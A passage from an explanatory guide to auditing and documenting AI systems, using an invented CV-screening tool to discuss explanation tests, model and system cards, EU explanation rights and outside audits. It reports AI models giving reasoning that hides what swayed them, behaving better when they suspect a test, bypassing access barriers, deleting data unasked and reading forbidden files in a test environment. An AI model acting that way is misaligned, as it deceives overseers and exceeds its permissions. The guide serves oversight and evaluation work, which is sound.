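**Stability.** The explanation should stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added the same constant to every pixel of an image and adjusted the network to cancel it out, so the outputs were identical. Some methods still highlighted different pixels. For the CV tool, a reviewer can run the explanation ten times on each of 100 CVs, then convert the CVs to another file format and repeat the test. If the main reason changes for 15 of the 100 CVs, about one applicant in seven would get a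 reason that depends on chance or formatting.

**Agreement between methods.** LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, scores many slightly altered versions of an application and fits a simple model to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, more than 80 per cent of whom had seen such methods disagree. The paper also compares six methods on several kinds of data and finds frequent disagreement. Practitioners mostly resolved disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

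Two methods can disagree without either being faulty, as the two reference applicants show. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because both can use the same bad reference. A reviewer who finds a disagreement should test the competing reasons directly on the model, by changing the gap and the degree and checking how the scores change.

Phillips and colleagues describe tests in which people see an explanation and then predict what the system will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests for five explanation methods on text and tabular data, asking participants to predict the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. LIME improved their predictions for tabular data by about 11 percentage points, but very few of the other cases showed clear evidence of a benefit. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones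 helped. A vendor's survey showing that "92 per cent of recruiters found the explanations clear" is therefore poor evidence that the recruiters understood the system.

An explanation can make people worse at spotting errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people in a series of experiments to estimate flat prices with a model's help. Only some participants could see the model's workings. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs. But people who could see the workings were less able to notice the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The employer's recruiters are supposed to catch the tool's errors, so a test for them should include some scores that are plainly wrong.

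Explanations for applicants need a different test. The employer could show 40 of last year's applicants an explanation of an invented rejection and show another 40 only the decision. It could then ask both groups which of several changed CVs would have passed and what they would write in a complaint. Groups this small would reveal only a large benefit, but an explanation with a smaller benefit is probably not worth much to applicants.

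Vendors can also make explanations that mislead, so somebody outside the vendor's control should run at least the fidelity check.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

Some recruitment tools now use a large language model to score a CV and write a paragraph justifying the score. The paragraph reads like a recruiter's note, and many models also produce a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Experiments are needed to establish whether this text reflects what determined the answer.

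In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

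In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found much lower rates of a different fault. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that argues for "yes" both times is not reasoning from the facts. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did badly in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which something improper had already influenced the answer, and such cases may be rare in ordinary use.

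A model's explanation can omit factors that influenced its decision, including in hiring. Karvonen and Marks tested models with invented job applicants and found biased interview rates. The models' reasoning gave no indication that race or sex had played any part, so a recruiter who checked it for signs of prejudice would have found none.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, because the text is then part of the calculation. This is plausible for a long proof, but sorting a CV into "interview" or "reject" is easy for a modern model, which can reach its answer first and add the reasons afterwards. As models improve, they will probably be able to do more tasks that way.

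All these models have successors, which may behave better or worse, so the reviewer should test the version in the product. If the tool's explanation gives a lack of management experience as the reason for a low score, the reviewer should add some to the CV and score it again. The reviewer should also change something the explanation did not mention, such as the name or the career gap. If that changes the score, the explanation was incomplete. Until a tool has passed such tests, the employer should not copy its explanations into rejection letters as the reasons for its decisions.

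### What a person can demand under EU law

The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and another Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

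On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that, under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. In the judgment, available on BAILII, the Court called this a "genuine right to an explanation" and based it on the person's right to contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it.

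Under the judgment, an organisation cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It must explain its system even if the system is complicated. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, could be sufficient. The Austrian court still has to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

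Companies cannot refuse to explain an automated decision just by claiming a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling helps applicants in principle, but CK, the applicant in this case, had waited more than five years since her first court victory in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

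The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which include the invented employer's rejections because nobody reads the CVs below the cut-off. The employer would have to explain which of the applicant's data the tool used and how. "Your CV scored 20 and the cut-off was 38" would not be enough. If the vendor will not reveal enough for the employer to write this explanation, the employer has a legal problem that the vendor's review cannot solve, so it should agree on access to explanations before signing the contract.

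Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to cover decisions in which a human takes part. People can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the listed areas, which include recruitment. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

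*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, interprets Article 86 to mean that the system's output must have mattered to the decision but need not have settled it. If recruiters read every CV with the score beside it, the GDPR right might not apply, but Article 86 could. The manual also notes that the article does not specify in detail what to disclose. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That would bring it close to the standard in CK's case, but no court has yet confirmed this reading.

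It is also unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The article is in a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amended Article 113 postpones the rules that classify recruitment tools as high-risk until 2 December 2027. An employer could argue that no recruitment tool is "high-risk" before then, so nobody yet has the right to an explanation. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, and that the legislators did not postpone Article 86 itself. The legislators' reasons for the delay, given in the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, concern late standards and authorities and do not mention Article 86. The employer's argument seems slightly stronger on the wording of the Act, but an employer that prepares explanations now won't need to rely on it.

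Employers do not appear to be well prepared. The ICO examined automated decisions in recruitment with more than 30 employers and reported in March 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO found serious weaknesses in the employers' safeguards, risk assessments and transparency.

### Using a model that people can read

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the tool were a short table of points, such as 10 for a relevant degree and 3 for each year of experience. Anyone could add up the points to see why a CV got its score. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, because the model is its own explanation. Short decision trees are another example.

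The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that none is as accurate as a black-box model. An explanation added to a black-box model afterwards is a second model that imitates the original and can misrepresent how it works. She also argues that interpretable models are in many cases just as accurate, contrary to a common assumption.

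Other researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their case is strongest for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. A CV is partly free text, so other software must first turn it into "years of experience" and "relevant degree". If a language model does that, the table of points explains only the last step, and an applicant whose foreign degree the software failed to recognise will see a clear but misleading calculation. Vendors also have commercial objections, since competitors could copy a published table and applicants could write their CVs to fit it.

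Rudin's demand for proof is hard to meet strictly, because nobody can try every possible interpretable model. But the employer can ask the vendor to build one good points table from the same 40,000 applications and test it on the same CVs. Suppose the table agreed with experienced recruiters in 85 per cent of cases, against 87 per cent for the existing model. For this tool, a difference of two percentage points would be a weak reason to prefer the opaque model, because agreement with recruiters includes agreement with their mistakes. If the table agreed in only 70 per cent of cases, the vendor would have a serious argument for the opaque model, and the employer would need the four checks.

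A readable model still needs testing with users, as the experiment with flat prices showed. It may still penalise career gaps, but the employer would see the penalty in the table before rejecting anyone. Replacing the tool with recruiters would not guarantee better explanations, since Phillips and colleagues conclude from psychological research that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. A recruiter who says that a candidate "lacked focus" may also be reacting to the career gap, and nobody can check by repeating the recruiter's decision with the gap removed.

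## Writing and reading model cards and system cards

A buyer who wants to know how the CV tool performed in tests will usually start with the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a one- or two-page card that includes test results for different groups of people.

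### The nine fields, filled in for the CV tool

The proposal has nine sections. The right-hand column shows what an honest vendor might write.

| Section | What belongs there | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 3.2, March 2026. Our data team built it and answers questions. |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Scoring CVs for office jobs, where recruiters also read a sample of the rejected CVs. Not for driving or manual work. |
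| Factors | Groups and conditions that may change the results | Sex and type of degree. We have not tested by age or disability. |
| Metrics | Measures, cut-offs, and how the developer estimated uncertainty | Agreement with experienced recruiters on whom to interview, at our standard cut-off. Customers can set their own. |
| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developer chose them | 5,000 other applications to the six employers in our training data. We had no others. |
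| Training data | The same details, as far as the developer can publish them | 40,000 applications from 2017 to 2022. See the datasheet. |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | 87% agreement overall: 90% for 2,500 applicants with domestic degrees, 90% for 100 with foreign degrees, 84% for 2,400 with no degree. At one customer's cut-off, the impact ratio for women was 0.76. |
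| Ethical considerations | Risks to people and what the developer did about them | A low score can end an application. The model may repeat the mistakes of the managers whose choices it learnt from. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | Test again after changing the cut-off. Nobody has certified or approved this model. |

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the format with a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

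The invented employer's recruiters read none of the rejected CVs, so its use of the tool falls outside the card's intended use. The card's statement of intended use is a useful warning if the employer reads it before buying, but it also gives the vendor a defence if something goes wrong later.

The 87 per cent agreement rate should be compared with a baseline. Managers interviewed only 15 per cent of the applicants in the training data. If recruiters would have interviewed the same share of the test applicants, a program that rejected everyone would agree with them 85 per cent of the time. The vendor should state what share of the test applicants recruiters wanted to interview, and report agreement separately for those applicants and the rest.

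### Why a card has to give the size of each group

The CV tool's card reports 90 per cent agreement for applicants with domestic degrees and for those with foreign degrees, but the evidence for the two figures is very different. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. For the 100 applicants with foreign degrees, this gives 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or about 5.9 percentage points. For the 2,500 with domestic degrees it is about 1.2 points. The true rate for foreign degrees could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 96 per cent, so the tool might be no better for these applicants than for people with no degree. Without the counts, a reader would assume that the vendor had tested both groups equally well.

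Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, a common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of cases to estimate the highest plausible error rate. For example, if a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

### From model cards to system cards

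A chatbot combines a model with instructions, filters that block some requests, tools such as web search, and monitoring. Changing any of these can change what a user receives, so the largest developers now publish system cards, which cover safeguards and safety tests as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

Google splits this material across documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a short document it calls a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework. Someone who compares only the model card with an Anthropic or OpenAI system card will conclude that Google tested less than it did.

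System cards contain far more information than model cards about how a model behaves, but often less about how the developer built it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The model card format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has sections for most of this information.

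### What the 2026 cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI published major system cards two days apart in September 2026. The second was OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested | Catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, safety when acting as an agent, alignment, model welfare, general capabilities | Harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health answers, factual errors, alignment, how easily people can monitor the model, dangerous capabilities |
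| Who ran the tests | Mostly Anthropic, with outside testers including METR | Mostly OpenAI, with outside testers including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Gray Swan |
| Which version | The final snapshots unless stated otherwise; the text specifies Fable or Mythos | Often the model without the filters and other safeguards that users get |
| One thing the developer could not establish | Whether the model crosses a threshold for harmful manipulation | Whether a model with no failures in a test would behave well elsewhere |

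Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

The meaning of a test result depends on the model's version and settings. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for the general public, blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity that Mythos will answer for vetted customers. A test of Mythos therefore measures what the model can do, which may include answers that Fable users can't get. In an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests such as those on mental health at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use it. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit, so each result describes the model only at the setting tested.

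A test on the wrong version of a model can give almost the opposite result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of whether OpenAI's model would help people get round the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout. Both the 2.1 and 100 per cent figures are accurate, but either would mislead a reader who saw it alone.

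The same report shows how little time outside testers may have. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The testers chose their own methods and had time to prompt a repair, but OpenAI would have had only four days before release to address a serious new finding in the final report.

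Developers still run most of the tests themselves, so the cards are mainly first-party reports. Both September cards nonetheless include unflattering findings. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in an outside partner's test environment to read files it was not supposed to access, and that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

### What the developers could not establish

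In one test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises with forbidden shortcuts nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcuts in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test involved only two planted services in unusual exercises. The caution is justified, because in a different test, where the models met access errors and warnings during office work, Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19 per cent of runs.

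OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model, Astra. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags. However, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore also compared only the tasks where neither model had shown such signs, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that suspicion of a test explains Astra's lower count, but does not rule it out, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

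Anthropic's test of influence campaigns was inconclusive. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but they also mean that no score could have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, so the test was not much use for this decision.

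The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most of these cards, makes a related complaint about the one for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the company's second biological-risk threshold, but objects that readers cannot tell what score would have changed the decision. He describes the process as collecting data and then going by "vibes". In conformity assessment terms, Anthropic has a threshold described in words but no requirement precise enough for an outsider to judge against. He adds that the decisions are usually good, though readers have to take this on trust.

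### What a safety case adds

A system card may report hundreds of results without drawing an overall conclusion from them. A safety case, by contrast, must present an argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use in a certain setting, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of them for AI systems.

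A small version for the CV tool might begin with the claim that, at this employer's cut-off, the tool is no more likely to reject a qualified woman than a qualified man. The argument would be that recruiters can recognise qualified applicants from their CVs, that they read a representative sample without seeing the scores, and that the rejection rates in the sample therefore apply to all applicants. The evidence would be the counts from the sample. A critic can challenge each part, for instance by objecting that the recruiters may share the old managers' prejudices or that the sample is too small.

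In the invented example, the tool advances 70 per cent of qualified men and 55 per cent of qualified women. These figures contradict the claim, so the vendor would have to change the tool or withdraw the claim. A vendor could report the same figures in a model card without drawing a conclusion.

Anthropic's September card updates the claims and main argument of the company's earlier assessment of whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can see which evidence changed the rating and can argue that it should have risen further.

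A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed serious fire hazards. A safety case only helps if somebody competent tries to prove its claim wrong. In Britain's nuclear industry a regulator reads the case and can withhold permission, but neither the EU nor California gives a regulator this role for AI models.

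### How complete the cards are

*What's Documented in AI?* (2024), by Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues, is the largest study of model cards, but its data are now old. It analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face from 2022. About 74 per cent had something in the section on training, but only about 17 per cent covered limitations, 15 per cent evaluation and 2 per cent environmental impact. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose somewhat. The effect is uncertain with so few models, but the prospect of more downloads gives developers a selfish reason to write better cards.

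*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared cards with what experts think they should contain. It extracted 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on ethical AI, three documentation formats, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. The 2019 format covers 20 of the 43, so a developer who fills in every field will still omit more than half. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 requirements between them, and five from Hugging Face's most popular models covered 11. None of the ten dealt with explainability, and only one reported an audit.

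Several of the guidelines call for certification that a model complies with laws or standards. Puhlfürß and colleagues found no such information in the three formats or the ten cards. Ten cards are too few to measure how common any gap is, and some of the 43 requirements will not matter for every model. The finding about the formats is firmer because it concerns the templates that developers are copying. Since these have no field for certification, a card that doesn't mention it could mean that the developer never sought a certificate, applied and failed, or got one and did not think to include it. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by adding one line, as the CV vendor did under caveats.

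The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the biggest companies' disclosure on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index had added companies and changed its indicators, so the fall overstates how much any one company's disclosure declined. Companies were least open about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Like the completeness scores for dataset documentation, these scores measure disclosure and not quality.

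Cards can also give a result without explaining how anyone obtained it. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, argue that model cards treat evaluation as a secondary matter. Their alternative, from the AI research group at Meta, is a questionnaire with 27 questions under five headings:

- context (who made the test, and when)
- scope (what it measures)
- structure (what data it contains)
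- method (who or what judges the answers)
- alignment (how reliable and valid the results are)

For the CV tool's 87 per cent, the form would show whether one recruiter or several judged each CV, whether they had seen the score, and whether any test CVs were also in the training data. It should also show how often the recruiters agreed with each other. If two recruiters reach the same decision only 88 per cent of the time, a tool that agrees with them 87 per cent of the time is doing about as well as this test can measure. Bordes and colleagues tried the questionnaire on three well-known benchmarks: ImageNet, HumanEval and MT-Bench. Their trial shows that the form can be used for different kinds of test, but it doesn't show whether busy developers will fill it in or readers will use it.

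### Documents that developers now have to produce

Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish any of this. The EU and California now require some documentation from the makers of large models.

| Document | Who produces it | Who sees it | Does an authority approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Providers of general-purpose models that follow the EU code of practice | Companies building on the model receive part of it; the AI Office and national authorities can request more | No |
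| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Providers of the most powerful models that follow the code | The AI Office | No |
| California transparency report | Developers of frontier models | The public | No |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

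The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which covers a model's architecture and size, distribution, acceptable uses, training process and data, and use of computing power and energy. The form specifies who should receive each item, so a company building on the model sees less than the AI Office can ask for. Providers must keep each version for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the CV vendor had built its tool on a general-purpose model from a company that signed the code, the vendor could ask that company for the relevant parts of the form, and the employer could ask whether the vendor had done so.

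For models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, the safety chapter requires providers to send the AI Office a further report. The provider must describe its risk assessment and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so this report is the closest of the three documents to a safety case. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later in some circumstances. The AI Office can ask questions, evaluate the model, demand changes and impose fines. But the provider does not have to wait for the AI Office's agreement before releasing the model, so a submitted report is not evidence that the AI Office found it convincing.

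California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report giving their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in a system card instead of a separate document. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy both the Californian law and the EU code, among other regimes.

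SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from a report, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state does not check the report before release, so a developer that claims to be "SB 53 compliant" is claiming to have published a document, which can lawfully describe a dangerous model.

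None of this covers the CV vendor's own model, which is neither general-purpose nor anywhere near the Californian threshold.

### Late, missing and outdated cards

Before SB 53, a developer could release a model first and document it later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks afterwards. Google had called the first release experimental, but the public could already use it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment on AI safety. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August.

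Other models never got a card. OpenAI did not write one for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. More recently, its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. The first thing to check in a card is therefore the exact product name, because a missing warning means little if the card describes another version. Developers can also cover new products in additions to older documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and the original Astra card now has an added appendix on two smaller models and another on always-on agents.

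Cards also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original tests wrongly, so scores copied from the first version are wrong. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name.

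These corrections are to the companies' credit, because a changelog shows readers what was wrong. If a card has no date or version, readers can't tell whether the developer still stands by its numbers. Anyone who relies on a card should save a dated copy and check again whenever the supplier switches models. A switch can come soon after a card is published. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after publishing the Fable 5.1 card.

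### Voluntary or mandatory disclosure

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point out that the best cards go far beyond what the law requires. A small developer could fit California's basic list on one page. Supporters also fear that legal duties will make the documents worse, because lawyers will remove candid passages, such as the one about Mythos 5.1 escaping its test environment, if they could later support a lawsuit. Fixed forms also go out of date. A form designed in 2019 would have had no field for whether a model suspects it is being tested.

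The case for requiring companies to publish cards rests mainly on what they did when cards were voluntary. Gemini's late card broke no law, and average scores on the transparency index fell as competition grew. As with New York's bias audits, companies with poor results also have the strongest reason to publish nothing. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that some developers treat cards as marketing, describing strengths in detail and risks only briefly.

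The fear about candour is reasonable, but SB 53 partly addresses it by punishing false statements instead of bad results. A law like this can reliably secure a document's existence, date and minimum contents, but it cannot make a developer choose a hard test. Lawmakers would struggle to write a rule that did, because models change every few months. Combining a legal minimum with voluntary detail therefore seems better than relying on either alone, provided that someone outside the company checks whether the required information is true.

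The employer buying the CV tool can write its own minimum documentation requirements into the contract without waiting for legislation. It could require a dated card for every version, listing the changes since the previous one, before that version scores any applicants.

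## Bringing in outside auditors and certification bodies

Nobody independent of both companies has examined the CV tool. Either company could hire an outside auditor to write a report, or the vendor could apply to a certification body. An audit is easier to arrange because the parties can choose the question the auditor will answer, while a certifier needs a scheme with fixed requirements.

### What to agree before an audit

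According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an auditor uses criteria to judge whether evidence supports a claim within a particular scope. For the CV tool, the claim could be that the impact ratio for women is at least 0.8, and the scope could be version 3.2 at this employer's cut-off.

The choice of criterion can decide the result. A tool with a measured ratio of 0.81 passes if the measured ratio has to reach 0.8. When tested on the employer's 2,000 applicants, the same tool fails if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval has to lie above 0.8, because that requires a measured ratio of about 0.94. The vendor and the employer should agree on the criterion and five other terms in advance.

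| Term | What the vendor might offer | What the employer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The auditor confirms the vendor's own tests | A stated requirement, tested by methods the auditor chooses |
| Scope | The model at the vendor's standard cut-off | The tool as this employer uses it, with freedom to pursue unexpected problems |
| Access | A demonstration account | The live version, its logs and all past test results |
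| Independence | A firm that also advises the vendor | A firm with no other work for the vendor |
| Pay | Half the fee on delivery of a "satisfactory" report | A fixed fee, whatever the finding |
| Publication | The vendor decides after reading the report | The full report for the employer and a summary for applicants |

Most of the right-hand column adapts advice from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the largest AI developers. The paper recommends letting the audited company correct factual errors in a draft, but keeping its comments on record. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The paper also suggests that when a company publishes only a summary, the auditor should confirm that the summary is fair. This takes little work and stops a vendor from leaving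 out unfavorable findings.

An auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the client if it wants to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. For a consultancy with fees of £2 million a year, that threshold would be £200,000 or £300,000 from the CV vendor.

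The term "third-party audit" is ambiguous. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls an audit second-party whenever the auditor has a contract with the audited company. Brundage and colleagues count paid auditors as third parties if they are independent. The consultancy's "Independent bias review" would be second-party under the *Going pro?* definition, and first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions if the vendor controlled the work.

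Auditors can borrow rules from accountancy. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the British accountants' body ICAEW, quotes its head of technology policy as saying that auditors can apply the general assurance standard ISAE 3000 to AI, though people still debate whether it is sufficient. The standard allows two levels of conclusion. With "limited assurance", the auditor reports finding nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor has done more work and states that the claim is right. A limited assurance conclusion can sound reassuring even if the auditor looked at very little.

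An audit report can itself contain an attestation, but many auditors only report their findings, and the reader then has to decide whether the tool is good enough.

### What each level of access lets an auditor verify

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, data and internal test results.

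| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can verify about the CV tool | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Datasheet, model card, policies | Whether the documents are complete and consistent | Whether they are true |
| Black-box | Can submit CVs and see the scores | How the tool scores those CVs, and whether changing a name changes a score | How it treats CVs nobody tried |
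| Grey-box | Also sees some internal values, such as probabilities | How confident the model was in each decision | Most of the model's workings |
| White-box | The full model, including its weights | Whether the model has learnt a stand-in for sex | How the vendor chose its data and tests |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, logs, code, internal tests | Whether the vendor ran the tests it reports and left out bad results | That the vendor has handed over everything |

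The last row does not depend on the ones above it, and it may be the most valuable for the CV tool. The tool's main flaw is that its training label records whom managers chose to interview. An auditor would find this in an afternoon with the training data, but could study the model's weights for months without learning it.

Black-box testing is weak at finding rare faults. Suppose the tool misreads one CV in 1,000. An auditor who submits 500 random CVs has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

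Auditors sometimes need other resources more than they need further access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three audits, varying the access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the program that analysed the answers.

- In the first, the auditor estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups. More queries and a larger analysis program helped more than a view inside the model.
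- In the second, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. Here a view inside the model was decisive.
- In the third, the auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one internal layer was crucial, while extra data and computing power helped modestly.

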